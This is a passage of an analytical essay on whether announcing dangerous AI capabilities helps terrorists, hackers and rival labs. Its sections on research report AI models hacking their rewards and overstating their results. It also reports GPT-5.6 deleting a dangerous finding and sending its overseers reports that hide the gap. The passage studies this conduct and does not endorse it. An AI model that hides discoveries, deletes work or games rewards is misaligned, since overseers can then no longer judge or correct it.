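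The other approach is to test people in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone on tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

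Together, the trials suggest that the models of mid-2025 helped people much more with planning than with hands-on work, as the theory of tacit knowledge would predict. The trials are weak evidence about late 2026, because models have improved a great deal since. The laboratory trial could also easily have missed a real but modest effect, because so few people finished in either group.

The newer evidence in Bergen's article is about what models will answer, which is less direct evidence of what a person can do. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 models about weapons of mass destruction and reported in July 2026 that 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available. A third of the models gave what the group considered real assistance with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. In June, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind warned that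 some systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures.

Bergen finds the present alarm more credible than the alarm of the 2000s because it comes from the industry's leaders rather than politicians. It is reasonable to think the leaders know more. But, as in the years before Zawahiri's message, famous and authoritative people are announcing that a terrible weapon is becoming easier to make. If the claim is accurate this time, the warning is more useful to both defenders and attackers than Cohen's was.

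So far, known terrorist use of AI has stayed close to methods terrorists already had. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, with training from the Islamic State. According to Bergen, the study shows no sign of work on weapons of mass destruction. A group that already builds bombs has much of the practical skill it needs to use AI's advice on explosives.

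### Software, where success is easier

Very little of this protects software. Once one person has written a working attack, others can run it without understanding it. Attackers can also practise on their own computers, where a failed attempt wastes a few minutes and doesn't get anyone killed or arrested.

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that were not yet public. It found 18 such flaws, and after disclosure the volume of attacks on them rose by as much as 100,000 times. Silence would have spared most of the later victims but left the original ones exposed, because attackers had already been using these flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure. The later attacks also struck many machines whose owners had installed a fix, so the number of attacks overstates the damage.

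Attackers have also become faster. Mandiant, Google's security firm, found that attackers took an average of 63 days after the release of a fix to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, but 5 days in 2023. This drop came well before the rise in AI-assisted attacks of 2026. The averages cover only flaws that somebody exploited, and attackers ignore most published flaws. Of the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2023 data, attackers had used 97 before any fix existed, so they did not learn of those flaws from an official announcement.

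Neither study isolates the effect of a bare pointer, because disclosure usually combines the news that a flaw exists with a description, a fix that reveals where the flaw was, and often a working attack. In a 2018 case, these came out in stages. On 21 March the security team of Drupal, a program that runs websites, announced that it would fix a highly critical flaw a week later. It asked site owners to set time aside, because attackers might develop an exploit within hours or days of the fix, but it gave no details of the flaw. The fix came out on 28 March. On 12 April researchers at the security company Check Point published a full technical explanation, somebody else posted working attack code, and attacks began within hours.

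Here the bare notice produced no visible wave of attacks in its first week, and the fix produced none in the following two weeks. The attacks surged only after the details were published. One case proves little, and skilled attackers may have studied the fix and broken into a few valuable sites without anyone noticing. But it suggests that in 2018 most attackers were waiting for somebody else to do the difficult part, as we would expect from Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". An attacker with a capable AI model no longer has to wait as long.

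Fang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, measured how much direction such a model needs by testing AI agents on 15 known flaws in real software. An agent using GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, exploited 13 of them when given the public description of each flaw. Without the descriptions it exploited one, although it identified the right flaw about a third of the time. Every weaker model they tested failed on all 15 even with the descriptions.

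A public description contains more than a pointer does, since it usually names the kind of flaw and sometimes the part of the program where it lies. The gap between 13 and one is therefore an upper limit on how much a bare claim would have helped GPT-4. GPT-4 is now very old, and today's strongest models find flaws on their own, so a hint probably helps them less. The danger lies with models that, like GPT-4 then, are good enough to exploit a flaw but poor at finding one. Telling someone who runs such a model which program to search, and roughly where, could give them most of the help they need.

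## Whether news of a capability speeds up rival developers

Most of the attackers in the historical record lacked skill, so they were still far from having a weapon after hearing that one was possible. But a rival developer already has the researchers, the chips and usually a model nearly as good, and may only need a reason to use them on one problem instead of another.

News of a result may redirect effort even if no method comes with it. Suppose a laboratory could spend $5 million attempting something it would value at $20 million. If it gives the attempt a 10% chance, the attempt is worth only $2 million on average, so the laboratory spends the money elsewhere. When a competitor announces the result, the laboratory may raise its estimate to 50%, making the attempt worth $10 million. But the news can also discourage a rival. If coming second is worth only $8 million, the attempt is worth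 $4 million at those odds, and the laboratory still won't make it. This discouragement should matter more for a famous theorem, where whoever is first gets most of the credit, than for an ability that customers will pay for.

A rival's success soon after an announcement doesn't prove that the announcement caused it. If the rival had nearly finished already, the news helped little. The rival may also have used a published method or trained on the first model's outputs, neither of which it could have gotten from news of the capability alone.

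### GPT-3 and its imitators

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Within about a year and a half, Huawei, Naver, AI21 Labs and DeepMind had announced models of similar size or larger. The argument that GPT-3 set off imitators rests on this sequence and on the claim that few companies would have risked millions of dollars on a bigger language model before GPT-3 made the investment look much safer.

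The sequence of events fits, but OpenAI had given the imitators much more than news. Its paper described GPT-3's size, design and training data, and outsiders could soon try the model. So GPT-3 is better evidence about the effect of publishing research than about the effect of news alone.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubts that progress depends so heavily on who announces what. His example in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is prompted to write out its reasoning before it answers. The technique later became very important, but several people discovered it independently within just two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained the model.

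Yet the technique did not catch on widely until Google researchers published a paper about it in January 2022. People may have overlooked a good idea until an authoritative source drew attention to it. Christiano's explanation is instead that few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well. Poor performance can't be the whole explanation, because Christiano also notes that AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue goals by itself, became popular before it really worked. Far more people could use the models by then, so access probably mattered more.

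Christiano thinks news about capabilities speeds up AI mostly by attracting interest and investment, and only slightly by improving research. The people pushing hardest, he argues, already know what the models can do and are short of other things, such as chips and trained scientists. He also expects a later slowdown to offset part of any speedup. He guesses that speeding up AI by one day through better language-model agents slows it by about half a day later, because the easy improvements will already have been made, though he is sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. These guesses are part of a wider case for sharing such information, and they date from 2023, when investment in agents was small.

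### o1, R1 and a hidden method

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and showed users only a summary of that reasoning. The company cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the rest. It did disclose that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for good answers, and that results improved as the model spent longer thinking. Rivals therefore had the general idea and a working demonstration, but not detailed instructions for reproducing it.

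The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI previewed o1. DeepSeek knew of o1, since its paper compared the two models. It is much less clear when DeepSeek started, or whether it needed o1 to get the idea, because rumours about an OpenAI reasoning project called Q* had circulated since late 2023.

The low cost of DeepSeek's R1 is some evidence that news mattered. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the reasoning training cost about $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying model. Dozens of companies could have afforded that. If so few had done it, perhaps they did not expect it to work, and news of a success would remove that doubt. But the training also needed a strong underlying model, and DeepSeek had released its own only weeks before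 R1.

Another possible explanation is that access to OpenAI's models mattered more than news of what they could do. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI's researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees of its paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, though it acknowledged that the underlying model was trained on web pages, which include text written by AI. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that no copying had occurred, but he noted that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested it worked well enough without copying. If he is right, OpenAI did not deny DeepSeek anything essential by hiding o1's reasoning.

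DeepSeek's own release had a broader effect because it included a method and a downloadable model. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all the reinforcement-learning work on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. Nobody has made a comparable claim about an announcement alone.

### The same proof twice in a day

AI has since enabled two teams to reach a difficult result at almost the same time. *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* (Hall, 2026) describes two July papers on unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop anyone from splitting an encrypted message into two usable copies. The papers were submitted three hours apart, one by Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the other by Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at two University of California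 campuses.

Neither team was reacting to the other's result. Ragavan sent the proof to a friend, who was in a meeting with Ananth and heard there that a second proof existed. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the open problem at the same institute earlier that month, and both teams gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan let the model work for two hours at a time and redirected it in between, while Ananth and Sahai used a system designed to make models propose and criticise solutions.

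Ragavan had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years before, and hearing that it was still open was enough to make another attempt worthwhile. So a pointer to an unsolved question played a part, but announcing a solution would have added at most a few hours' warning. Ananth said researchers who hear of an open problem now first check whether GPT can solve it.

In the November case, Anthropic and OpenAI themselves published proofs of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Valiant conjectured that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic formula, are different. VP contains the formulas that can be computed with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications, and VNP is a broader class that seemed to include much harder ones. Anthropic published its proof on 23 November. OpenAI published its own 3 hours and 47 minutes later, according to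 *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

OpenAI probably already had the proof, and Anthropic's release only prompted it to publish. WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI's change log dates its result to 6 November, 17 days before either company published. The log is OpenAI's own record, and the company has an interest in an early date. Still, it would have been very hard to produce the proof, a 30-page paper and a computer-checked version within four hours of Anthropic's release.

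The proofs also appear to be the work of separate teams that drew on some of the same sources. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the techniques looked similar, but the two bounds differ. Both papers concern the permanent, a formula computed from an n-by-n grid of numbers. Anthropic showed that the number of operations needed grows at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, while OpenAI's slightly weaker bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. OpenAI's paper credits an October result of Claude's for one of its methods, so publication did help OpenAI, though by supplying a method rather than by pointing to a possibility.

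According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), both companies had already announced on 26 October that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. Two such announcements on one day are unlikely to be pure coincidence, but as in November, the shared date is better evidence of when companies publish than of when they started work. By the end of October, each company knew that the other's models were working on the field's central problems, and Valiant's conjecture was an obvious next target.

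September's factoring records are harder to interpret. The security of RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its prime factors, and cryptographers measure progress against a public list of challenge numbers. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reported that Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the help of its coding agent, Devin. The previous record, set in 2020, was 829 bits. Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September, using Claude.

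Weis could easily have heard of Lu's record before finishing, but the dates don't show whether Weis started before or after it. News of the record would have revealed little about the mathematics, since the target numbers were public and the agents adapted open-source software that anyone could have used. It did reveal that an AI agent could adapt the software and that idle machines could do the rest. That might well have encouraged a second team, and a new record also gives others something to beat. The case is consistent with the news having a strong effect or no effect.

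The published cases also suffer from selection bias, and probably exaggerate how quickly rivals usually follow. Two proofs on the same day make a good story, but nobody writes an article when one company announces a result and no rival pursues it for a year.

### The Navier–Stokes rumour

The best evidence that news redirects a developer comes from a partly false rumour. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. They set an unreleased model to work on all the prize problems that were still open and a few other problems. About 88 hours after the first agents started, the system had settled one of the prize problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down.

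OpenAI says the rumour helped start the effort. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman: "We were curious if ours could do it too." Roughly 10,000 agents took part, and OpenAI's executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the agents' output across all the problems would have cost about $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model.

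The rumour grew out of work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had been studying related problems for most of a year and had made rapid progress since mid-August with help from both companies' models. *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they had solved only one portion of the problem. OpenAI therefore spent millions of dollars to match an achievement that did not yet exist, and succeeded. Like Zawahiri, it acted on an exaggerated claim, but it had the means to achieve what the claim described.

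Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI received more than a rumour. He called the two solutions almost identical where they overlap, asked whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned from his work, and suggested that his private sessions with its coding tool might have played a part. OpenAI has denied the allegations, as Scientific American noted. The company says that nobody there saw the pair's work before its release and that the proofs differ significantly, but it concedes that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If that happened, some of the pair's method leaked too, and the rumour explains less of how OpenAI reached its solution.

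The model's abilities also complicate the case. OpenAI says the attempt was inspired both by the rumours and by a "step change" in what its unreleased model could do. A company with such a model would probably have tried the most famous problems in mathematics before long, so the rumours probably only made the attempt happen sooner. The gap between 1 September and the date when OpenAI would have tried anyway could be a week or several months.

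Even so, the episode counts against part of Christiano's view. He expected the people closest to the models to respond least to news about them, but here they changed their plans within a day. His point about overall speed still holds, because they redirected effort rather than adding to it, and the chips searching for a proof were unavailable for other work. With a dangerous capability, though, the harm may come from which problem a rival turns to, even if AI overall advances no faster.

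OpenAI's way of searching also makes it less effective to withhold specifics, a common precaution. Bostrom's search argument assumes an adversary who can investigate only a few possibilities, but OpenAI did not need to know which problem had been solved because it could try all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to name the broken algorithms in December, which probably hindered a criminal gang more than a well-funded laboratory, since the laboratory could test every algorithm in common use. The two companies said they found the weaknesses separately, and if so, neither needed the other's news.

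### Models that had not heard of a method

A proof is an unusually convenient target, because the question is exact and a computer can check the answer. Much of what developers want to learn from each other, such as how to train a better model, is less exact and harder to check.

Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could reinvent a training method of that kind, which human researchers had recently developed. Two models that had never seen the method ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better, but neither fully solved the task.

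The difference may partly or wholly reflect the newer models' greater strength, since they might have beaten 15% without knowing anything about the method. Separating the two effects would require giving one model the same task twice, with and without the hint, as Fang and colleagues did when they gave GPT-4 software flaws with and without descriptions. Even then, a model that has read about a method may know how it works as well as that it works. A bare claim that a better method exists would reveal only that it works, so Epoch's comparison provides very little evidence about the effect of pointers alone.

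The first half of the test is more informative. Although GPT-5.6 Sol is the model family behind July's twin proofs, it recovered less than a sixth of a known improvement in training. This suggests that a secret about how to train models may last longer than a secret about a theorem. However, the models in this comparison worked mostly alone. A rival developer has human experts to direct its models, and its unreleased models may be better.

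### What the open-weight lag can and cannot limit

Staying silent about a capability withholds little once anyone can download a model that has it, because people can then run their own tests without the original developer's permission or safeguards. The time the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones therefore roughly limits how long silence can help.

Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) shows that a general average can understate the gap by about half for the ability that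 matters.

The difference changes the estimated harm. In the earlier example of an easy cyberattack, the pointer added about 3.4 successes when the rediscovery time was three months. It would add between 6.8 and 7.9 if attackers had to wait six or seven months to learn the same thing from an open-weight model.

The limit is looser for an unreleased model, because both estimates measure the lag from models that the public can already use. If a developer's internal model is four months ahead of its public ones, a three-month lag becomes seven months. A model may also be on thousands of computers before anyone asks the question that reveals an ability it already has.

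Other frontier developers don't have to wait for an open-weight release. The VP and VNP proofs suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic can be within weeks of each other on a hard problem. Silence might therefore keep a capability from the general public for half a year, but from the closest competitor for only weeks.

The lag also depends on how much companies say publicly. Developers of open-weight models have been reading their competitors' announcements for years, and R1 came soon after o1, while OpenAI was advertising what o1 could do. If the leading developers had all kept quiet, the followers might be further behind, so today's figures could understate how much a shared silence would slow them. One company keeping quiet while the others advertise would change little.

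### Whether rivals who know more take more risks

News about capabilities can also change how carefully rivals work. In a race where safety work slows developers down, learning that a competitor is close may tempt a developer to do less of that work. But without any news, a developer may also neglect safety because it wrongly believes it has fallen behind.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modeled this choice mathematically. They compared races in which nobody knows anyone's capability, each side knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had assumed in an earlier model that the more capable side always wins, and that only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed both assumptions, partly because leading laboratories were publishing their capabilities and still investing in safety, which the earlier model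 did not predict.

Their main addition is *decisiveness*, which measures how surely greater capability brings victory. At zero, each side is equally likely to win whatever it does. A formula that economists often use for contests has the same property and can illustrate why this matters. If two developers have capabilities a and b, and d is the decisiveness, then:

Chance that the first wins = a^d / (a^d + b^d)

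Suppose the two developers are equally capable, and either can gain 10% in capability by skipping some safety work. If a developer that skips the work wins, there is a 5% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. If neither skips it, each can expect half the prize. With d at 1, a developer that alone skips the work raises its chance of winning to 52.4%, but the risk of disaster lowers its expected share of the prize to 49.8%, so it does better to stay careful. With d at 10, its chance of winning rises to 72.2% and its expected share to 68.6%, so it does better to skip the work. The other developer has the same incentive. If both skip the work, they are equally capable again but still risk disaster, and each can expect 47.5% of the prize.

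Public knowledge is dangerous in the second race because the two developers learn that they are level. It does no harm in the first race, where developers have nothing to gain by cutting corners even if they know they are level. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar pattern in their fuller model. When decisiveness is low, the race is safe regardless of what anyone knows. As decisiveness rises, private knowledge is at first the most dangerous, and public knowledge becomes the most dangerous only when the race is highly decisive.

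If the model also allows the loser's carelessness to contribute to a disaster, a lagging developer becomes more careful, because its choices matter even if it loses. But each side also gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it has more reason to shirk, as countries do with carbon emissions. The second effect is stronger in the model, so overall risk goes up.

For AI, then, whether public knowledge of capabilities is harmful depends largely on how decisive the race is, and developers disagree about that. People should worry about such knowledge if they expect the first company to automate AI research to keep its lead for good, but prefer it if they expect luck and imitation to change who leads. The year's twin proofs show that two companies are close, which makes cutting corners tempting in a decisive race, but they don't show that the race is decisive.

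The model is also about how capable each side is, whereas a pointer can reveal that a particular thing is possible at all. The model does not cover a company that hears a rumour and sends 10,000 agents after a new target. And OpenAI and Anthropic can already see from each other's releases that they are close, so keeping one capability secret would not stop them from knowing this. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

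## AI models as readers of warnings and finders of dangerous results

So far, the audience for warnings and other pointers to dangerous possibilities has been people, such as terrorists, criminals and rival engineers. AI models now read them too, because developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, including research papers, news stories and novels about AI systems that turn on their makers. Describing a kind of misbehaviour could therefore make a model trained on the description more likely to behave that way.

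Bostrom's search argument doesn't explain this, because the model isn't looking for a way to do harm. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. If someone then asks it to act as an AI assistant, it draws on what the text taught it about how AI assistants behave. Developers try to correct the result in post-training, where they train the model to be helpful and refuse harmful requests.

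### What models pick up from text about misbehaviour

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested the effect with reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they used an AI model to write two sets of documents. One set described a fictional world in which Claude always hacks its rewards when it gets the chance, and the other described a world in which it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no examples of it. They continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave the models tasks designed to elicit cheating.

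In the largest model, the documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. In a version of Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the first set raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. One model showed no increase, and the researchers don't know why. Some of the hacking was mild, since one test measured only whether a description of a painting used pretentious language. Attempts to overwrite the test that graded the model's code were far rarer, occurring in 0.09% of cases with the documents and 0.02% without them.

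The reassuring documents reduced cheating in the largest model, but they also made it reason more often about how to earn reward. The share of responses with such reasoning rose from 0.5% to 2.2%, compared with 7.3% after the documents about cheating. Hu and colleagues think the reassuring documents had this effect because some of them described following the user's wishes as the best way to maximise reward. This resembles an attention hazard, because even text that denied the misbehaviour drew the model's reasoning towards reward.

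Realistic post-training removed most of the harm. Attempts to overwrite the test fell to zero or nearly zero, and deception returned to normal except under one training method, where deceptive reasoning stayed at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, some of which may be due to chance. Another experiment suggests that post-training can hide an effect without erasing it. Models that had read documents about cheating and were then trained to be helpful rarely reasoned about reward. But when the researchers later rewarded hacking, these models began to reason about reward much more than models that had not read the documents.

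The experiment used far more text than any one author could publish. The documents about cheating came to 149.9 million tokens, or fragments of words, and the models trained on them three times. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, which is still nearly 9,000 essays of 5,000 words each. The documents also made much stronger claims than an honest report could, such as "Claude will always reward hack" rather than "Claude hacked its reward in 4.7% of our tests".

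Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more natural test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of mostly ordinary web text. They trained one model on the unfiltered text and another on a version with most discussion of AI removed. For two more models, they added about 1% artificial documents to the unfiltered text, showing AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave the models questions that offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the system's developers intended. The added documents covered the scenarios in only some of the questions.

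| Training text | Misaligned choices in covered scenarios | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Both studies found that text about misbehaving AI makes misbehaviour somewhat more likely before post-training. But in the newer one, the added warnings had a small effect that did not spread to other scenarios, while the good examples had a large effect that did. The drop in misbehaviour after filtering suggests that the web's existing discussion of AI makes models somewhat more likely to misbehave.

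The studies agree less about what survives post-training. After post-training, the model trained throughout on text about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the same kind of material only near the end of pretraining, they found increases in misalignment that persisted. If larger models behave the same way, how late warnings appear in the training data may matter as well as how many there are.

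Choosing between two written options is a weak test of what an AI agent would do with real tools. The models were also far smaller than those frontier developers sell. The researchers could afford only one training run of each kind, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

How a text explains misbehaviour may also matter. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes models that learned to hack their rewards in training and then became misaligned in other ways. When one added line in the instructions presented the hacking as acceptable, the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, even though the models still hacked more than 99% of the time. The proposed explanation is that models learn from pretraining to associate reward hacking with misalignment in general. If so, writers who present every small cheat as the first sign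 of a treacherous AI may strengthen that association. But the experiment changed the instructions, not the pretraining text, so it supports this only indirectly.

### Keeping new threats private

If warnings can teach models to misbehave, one response is to keep descriptions of new threats off the public internet and send them only to people who can act on them. A moderate version applies only to threats that nobody has discussed publicly, that only a specialist would notice, or that would be exceptionally horrific.

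Silence is most useful when a threat is new, since a model can hardly imitate a story that nobody has written. But one essay is unlikely to have much effect. Tice and colleagues used an average of 2,780 documents about misaligned AI for each scenario, or roughly 2 million tokens, and the misalignment rate in those scenarios rose by only 6 percentage points. The greater danger would come from thousands of articles, forum posts and stories repeating an idea, and whoever first published the idea has little control over those. It is also unclear how the effect changes with scale. A few thousand documents would be negligible for a model trained on trillions of tokens if the effect depends on their share of the training text, but they could still matter if it depends on their number.

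Secrecy also hinders safety research, because people outside the large companies would not hear about the newest threats and so could neither study them nor point out that a supposed threat was mistaken. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its models had fabricated information or hidden things from testers. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that the company did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Without the examples, outsiders would have had to take that judgement on trust.

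Secrecy could make the models less safe. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that post-training can remove most of the effect, but developers can train against a specific threat only if they know about it. Every company that trains a powerful model, including those that release open-weight models, would therefore have to be told privately, and a secret shared that widely may leak.

Developers could instead filter the material out of the training text, which keeps it from models but leaves people free to read it. This is hard to do well when the subject is widely discussed. Tice and colleagues' filter searched for listed terms and removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including text about fictional villains such as HAL 9000. A filter like that discards a lot of harmless writing, misses threats described in words not on its list, and works only for the developers that use it.

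Adding good examples worked better than filtering and did not require removing the warnings. Many of the added documents describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so they still describe the threat. The models lost an average of 2 to 4 percentage points on tests of general ability. *Alignement pretraining could backfire*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this training could make a more capable model deeply distrustful of its creators. The post describes this argument as speculative, and Tice and colleagues' models were too weak to test it.

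The case for keeping a text private is much stronger when it would help a model evade its developers. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions about how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help the model infer when somebody is watching. A company can say that it monitors reasoning without publishing the details. The evidence so far suggests that publishing ordinary descriptions of what might go wrong does little harm, most of it correctable, and researchers would lose a good deal by keeping them secret.

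### When the model makes the discovery

A developer can decide whether to announce a dangerous result only if it knows about the result. As AI agents do more of the research, the developer may first hear of a discovery from the model that made it, or never hear of it.

In *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer* (November 2026), Kezin, hronir and Chua tested four models by telling each that it was an autonomous research agent and had discovered and verified a result no human could find in a lifetime. The model had to report its progress to an organisation and could send no other message. They also told it that these reports often leaked to the military.

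Each prompt gave one main finding and two or three others from the same field (mathematics, biology or physics). The researchers tested eight main findings in each field, five of them dual-use, meaning usable for good or harm. They kept the other findings the same within each field so that they could trace any change in a model's behaviour to the main one. The prompts did not call any finding dangerous or mention weapons or misuse. In one mathematics case, the model learned only that it had proved a fast way to factor numbers and verified it on 4,096-bit inputs. It had to work out that this would break RSA and much of today's other encryption.

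When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was told that reports leaked to the military, it left the dangerous finding out of 93% of them. In 57% of episodes it also deleted the result. If the two figures cover the same episodes, GPT-5.6 kept the result but did not mention it in about 36%. In one episode that Kezin and colleagues describe, the model erased the only copy of the factoring proof, then looked through the routine files and reported only the ordinary results. Another of its reports, however, described the factoring result and recommended treating it as a top priority.

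OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted the finding, and whenever they did, they said so in the report. They received the same scenario as GPT-5.6, so it is hard to blame GPT-5.6's behaviour entirely on the prompt.

### Silence towards an overseer

Kezin and colleagues compare the models' choice with that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who worked out in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and filed a secret patent on it the next year. Szilard's patent, though secret, left a record with a patent office, while GPT-5.6 often left no record with anyone.

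When a company keeps a capability from the public, people inside the company still know about it and can consult experts, warn a government, prepare a defence or change their minds. Anthropic and OpenAI could do all of this after they withheld their cryptographic methods in December. But when a model keeps a discovery from its overseers, the humans who ought to decide what to do, whoever they are, can't do so, because the overseers don't know there is anything to decide.

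The overseers also need the model's reports to judge the model itself. A developer that hears only about routine findings may conclude that the model cannot make dangerous ones, and give it more freedom or release it with weaker safeguards. The developer also cannot tell whether the model left something out to protect the public or for a worse reason, because the report would look the same either way.

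Deletion also can't be undone if the model has misjudged the danger. If, as the prompt assumes, no human could find the result in a lifetime, deletion might suppress it for decades. But another copy of the model or a rival's model might find it much sooner, as July's twin proofs in cryptography suggest. Deletion would then have protected the public only briefly, and defenders would have lost time they could have spent replacing RSA.

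In GPT-5.6's defence, it had no safe way in the scenario to tell only the overseers. Anything in the report might reach the military. Even an admission that the model had deleted a dangerous result would be a pointer, and a government that read it might run its own models on the same problem. Leaving the finding out of a report that might leak, but keeping the files, is therefore much easier to defend than deleting them without telling anyone, because the overseers could still find the result in the files.

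### From a staged scenario to real work

The 93% figure applies to a model that expects its only message to leak to the military. Few research agents work under those conditions, so the figure doesn't estimate how often GPT-5.6 hides discoveries from its users. The model might have reported far more if it had been given a secure channel, automatic backups and permission to flag a finding without describing it, all of which a real developer could provide.

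The model may also have treated the scenario as fiction. The prompt described it as having proved an extraordinary theorem but included no proof for it to examine. A model that responds to a scenario as fiction may play the part of a conscientious scientist, and deleting an imaginary proof destroys no work. In a real case, the work would involve months of computation and a user who wanted the result.

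It is also unclear how far the deletions were deliberate. In July, *Пользователи GPT-5.6 столкнулись с удалением личных файлов и баз данных* (Antipov, 2026) reported that users of GPT-5.6 had lost personal files and databases. The article treats the loss as an error that a person would have noticed at once. A model that sometimes deletes valuable files by mistake might also delete a proof by mistake. But carelessness doesn't explain the pattern very well, because in the factoring episode the model deleted the most dangerous result, kept the routine files and then wrote a report that concealed the gap.

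The study is therefore good evidence that a widely used model can hide a dangerous discovery without being told to, and that models differ greatly in this respect. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens. A better estimate would come from repeating the test with real results the model had worked out itself, and with a secure channel in half the cases. If GPT-5.6 reported its findings through the secure channel, the leak would explain most of its silence. If it still deleted them, developers could not rely on its reports to learn what it had discovered, and would need to keep copies of its work that it could not erase.

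## What silence costs and whether it would hold

Silence about a dangerous capability deprives defenders of a warning, and it helps only if the secret lasts. The fullest record of scientists trying to keep a possibility secret without government orders comes from 1939 and 1940, when a handful of physicists tried to stop their colleagues from publishing on nuclear fission.

### Szilard's campaign

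Leo Szilard had secretly patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934. In January 1939, he learned that uranium nuclei could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, a bomb might be possible. Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about whether it did. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart used letters, telegrams and interviews to piece together what followed.

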